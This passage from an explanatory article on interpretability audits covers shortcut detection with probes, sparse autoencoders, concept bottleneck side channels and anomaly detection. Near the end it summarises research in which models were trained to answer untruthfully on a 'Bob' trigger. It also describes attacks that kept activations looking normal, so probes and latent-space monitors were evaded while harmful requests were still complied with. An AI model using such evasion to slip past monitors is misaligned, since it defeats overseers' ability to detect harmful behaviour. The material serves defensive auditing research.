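Auditors also need to know how well surface features of the input predict the attribute being probed. Suppose a probe on the residual identifies women's biographies with 92% accuracy, but a simple classifier that only counts words reaches 91%. The probe may have detected only "she" and "her". A better test is to train both on ordinary biographies and test them on biographies without pronouns, titles or first names. If the word counter falls to 55% but the probe falls only to 80%, the residual contains less obvious information about gender. For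 images, a classifier trained on average colour and brightness can replace the word counter.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the signal is absent. A property that occurs in one text in a thousand gives only 100 positive examples in 100,000 texts, which may be too few to train on. A linear probe can also miss information that a small neural network would find, as happened with race in chest X-rays.

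### Step 4: Train a second dictionary

Auditors can look for content that nobody has named by training another SAE on what the first one missed. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version of this called boosting, which trains several SAEs in sequence, each on the residual of the one before, and adds up their outputs. The new SAE also minimises squared error, so it will tend to pick up the strongest and most common leftovers and miss much of the rest, as happened with the second SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained.

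Training on a narrow subject helps an SAE capture rare features. If a feature is a thousand times as common in the chosen texts, giving it a latent removes a thousand times as much error per text. Koriagin and colleagues kept their SAE fixed and trained a small second one, with 1,024 latents and about 5 active at a time, to predict the first SAE's residual on texts about a single subject or in a single language. The FVE rose from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian, from 0.35 to 0.70 on Japanese and from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry. On general text it hardly changed. Retraining the original SAE on the new subject gave an even higher FVE there, but the FVE on general text fell from 0.72 to about 0.5.

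The new latents included one for oxygen in chemical contexts, while the closest latents in the original SAE were about numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. So the residual contained readable content, most of which seems to have been ordinary subject matter. Koriagin and colleagues didn't look for shortcuts. They warn that training a second SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens can reduce the FVE on general text by up to 31%, so the second SAE also needs to be checked on text outside its subject.

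Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start from a few examples of the subject, retrieve similar texts from a large general collection and train an existing SAE further on them. For physics, they expanded a sample of about 9,000 tokens to 14 million. They also tried replacing the average loss with a "tilted" one,

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

where a larger t gives more weight to the texts the SAE reconstructs worst. If two texts have losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is about 2.9. In their experiments, tilting helped SAEs to cover rare words, at the cost of a slightly higher average error.

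They came closest to a test on a shortcut when they used a specialised SAE to remove gender from the classifier that separates professors from nurses. They specialised the SAEs using five biographies and 8 million tokens of retrieved text. They also tried a general SAE cut down to an eighth of its latents, to imitate a dictionary with many features missing. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

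| SAE used | After deleting gender latents | After deleting and retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to one eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from the cut one | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised SAE's 12.5-point advantage almost vanishes after retraining. Even the comparison before retraining may be unfair, because the latents to delete may have been chosen differently for each SAE. Muhamed and colleagues say they chose them using the labelled, balanced data, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have. But their figures for the general SAE are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who chose the latents by reading what activated them.

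With the cut-down SAE, the classifier's answers still matched gender 69% of the time after deletion and retraining, compared with 52% with the full SAE. Deleting latents leaves the unexplained part in place, so the classifier probably kept using gender information there. A shortcut can therefore survive in the unexplained part, at least when seven eighths of the dictionary has been removed.

To find out whether shortcuts are more common in the residual than in the explained part, reviewers should judge latents from both dictionaries in random order, without knowing which dictionary each came from. If 13% of the latents in one dictionary and 20% in the other were spurious, the reviewers would need to judge about 440 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

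Searching thousands of latents for any that correlate with a label also produces false discoveries. With 32,768 latents and a 1% threshold, about 330 would pass by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations with one another but no further connection to the label. Enkhbayar trains a classifier on the latents and copies together, then scores each latent by the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless latent is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are false.

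For sentiment in film reviews, the method selected 129 of 512 latents, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The guarantee depends on the latents following a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful because their values are mostly zero. Enkhbayar also first kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which would probably discard a rare shortcut before it could be tested. A latent that passes the test predicts the label, but the model may not use it.

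### Step 5: Intervene on what turns up

Auditors next have to change the suspected feature and see whether the model's answer changes. If the feature is a latent from the second dictionary, they can subtract its contribution from the activation and leave everything else unchanged, including the rest of the residual. They should do the same with other latents of similar strength and frequency, and measure the effect on the particular task. If deleting a "grass" latent lowers the "cow" score on images of meadows but not beaches, and deleting the comparison latents has little effect on either, the model is probably using grass to identify cows.

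Changing an answer by editing a latent doesn't prove that the latent is one of the model's own features, since the soft-frozen SAEs edited facts as well as ordinary ones did. The safest confirmation is to change the input as well, for example by replacing the grass in the photograph. Failing to change the answer is also ambiguous, because the network may have other copies of the signal, as seems to happen with race in X-rays. Deleting the suspected signal from the explained and unexplained parts together helps with this problem.

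Then someone has to go back to the description of the task and decide whether the cue is allowed.

### Step 6: Plant shortcuts to measure what the audit misses

If an audit finds no shortcuts, the model may have none or the audit may be poor at finding them. To estimate how likely each is, a separate team can train some models with planted shortcuts and some without, and give them all to the auditors in random order. The team has to confirm that each model with a planted shortcut uses it.

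Here is an invented example. The auditors receive 20 models with a planted shortcut and 20 clean ones. They find the shortcut in 14 of the first 20 and raise false alarms on 3 of the others, so they detect 70% of shortcuts and have a false-alarm rate of 15%. They then audit a new model. Before looking, they think there is a 30% chance that it relies on a shortcut. In 1,000 models like this one, they would expect:

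| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| No shortcut | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 315 | 685 | 1,000 |

If the result is clean, the chance of a shortcut is 90/685, or about 13%. In symbols,

P(shortcut | clean result) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 0.13

An alarm raises the chance to 210/315, or about 67%, so a third of the alarms would still be false. These results depend heavily on the prior. After a clean result, the chance is about 4% if the prior was 10% and about 35% if it was 60%.

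Twenty models of each kind are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88% for the detection rate and from 3% to 38% for the false-alarm rate. At the worst end of both intervals, a clean result leaves a 27% chance of a shortcut, barely below the prior. At the best end of both, it leaves a 5% chance. Both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, but the 13% figure is still rough. Estimating a detection rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 models with shortcuts.

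A larger worry is that planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones, because planters tend to choose strong cues that they can name. The auditors also know that about half of the models have something wrong with them. If the detection rate for natural shortcuts were only 35%, a clean result would lower the chance from 30% to about 25%. (The false-alarm rate has its own problem, because a "clean" model may have picked up a natural shortcut that nobody knew about.)

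It would help to plant shortcuts of varying strength and frequency, including some too weak for the SAE to reconstruct. The auditors could then report how the detection rate falls as the shortcuts get weaker. That seems much more useful than one overall rate, though it requires more models.

### Concept bottlenecks with a side channel

One can build a model that keeps the unexplained part separate, instead of searching for it afterwards. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and then computes the answer from these alone. The list of concepts is rarely complete, which lowers accuracy. Many newer versions recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that goes straight from the input to the final stage.

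One way to judge a list of concepts is the completeness score, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) define in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They take an ordinary trained network, measure how strongly each concept is present at one of its layers, and train a small translator to turn these measurements back into an activation. The rest of the network then produces an answer. The score is

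completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of full network − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is right 90% of the time, the concepts alone give 74% and guessing gives 10%, the score is 0.64/0.80 = 0.8.

The score measures whether the listed concepts are enough to get the right answer, not what share of the relevant concepts the list contains. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of yes-or-no concepts is present. Leaving out one concept makes the rest useless, so a list with 19 of 20 concepts scores 0. For finding shortcuts, the more important failure is a high score for a list that omits what the network uses. If every cow in the test photographs stands on grass, a list with "cow's outline" but not "grass" could score 1, even if the network relies entirely on the grass.

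Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, make a similar objection to a related score and measure reliance on the side channel directly. They replace the side channel with a value that is the same for every input, such as its average, and measure the fraction of answers that stay the same, which they call the sidechannel independence score. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%. The paper gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but its formula gives about 56% to 64%.

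They tested five designs on photographs of celebrities and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy used the side channel heavily, even in the addition task, where the concepts are the digits and contain everything needed. Training with a penalty for answers that change when the side channel is replaced largely fixed the problem for flexible models. In one simple model that judged whether a celebrity was young, many of the largest weights were on unlabelled numbers. With the penalty, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

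The penalty also clearly failed for models that could only combine concepts linearly. On addition, these models were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. The concepts were missing no information, so the side channel was making up for a weak final stage.

Another remedy is to switch the side channel off at random during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that this can control how much a model relies on its concepts, but that models trained with the channel off only 10% of the time stopped being interpretable once about 40% of the concepts were missing. Debot and Marra found that this method helped less than their penalty.

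This is unusually good evidence that a network may use an unexplained channel it doesn't need. But the independence score doesn't measure whether that channel contains shortcuts, and the prediction of a named concept can also rely on a shortcut. For example, a model with an independence score of 100% could still predict "whiskers" from the sofa that cats like to sit on.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

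Mechanistic anomaly detection checks one output at a time. The auditors collect inputs on which they trust the model, record its usual internal activity on them, and flag any later output that the model seems to have produced in an unusual way, even if the output itself looks normal. In a more ambitious version, they first identify which parts of the network account for its answers on the trusted inputs. For each new input, they then set the other parts to typical values and flag the output if this changes it.

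A simpler version measures how far an activation is from the trusted ones, dividing each squared deviation by its normal variance. In the toy layer with three numbers, the variances are 16, 4 and 1, so the score is

d₁²/16 + d₂²/4 + d₃²/1

where each d is a deviation from the mean. Every ordinary photograph scores 3. If all three numbers are above their means, adding 3 to the first raises the score to about 5, while adding 3 to the third raises it to 18. The method is therefore most sensitive to directions with little normal variance, which are the ones a summary trained on squared error tends to drop.

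A detector of this kind has worked in at least one controlled test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. The detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUC of 0.95. Such a result is most informative if the detector does not flag answers from a model in which the name makes no difference.

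Deliberate attacks are much harder to handle. Luke Bailey and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), got past probes, SAEs and detectors of unusual activations by searching for attacks that also keep the activations looking normal. Against probes for harmful requests, the attacks often cut the detection rate from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, evading detection made the model's work worse.

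False alarms are a problem even without an attacker. If one output in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad outputs but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. A detector based on the size of an SAE's residual would probably flag a lot of harmless Japanese text. Since a linear probe can predict most of the variation in the residual's size, it would make sense to flag only residuals larger than predicted. Muhamed and colleagues also point out that an error node doesn't distinguish one kind of rare feature from another. They suggest tagging latents for rare, worrying concepts in advance and investigating when one of them is strongly active.

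Anomaly detection suits rare triggers, such as a fork that makes the model label any photograph a cicada. It is much less suited to everyday shortcuts, such as using grass to recognise cows. If the trusted photographs show cows on grass, relying on grass is part of the model's normal behaviour, so the detector is unlikely to flag it.
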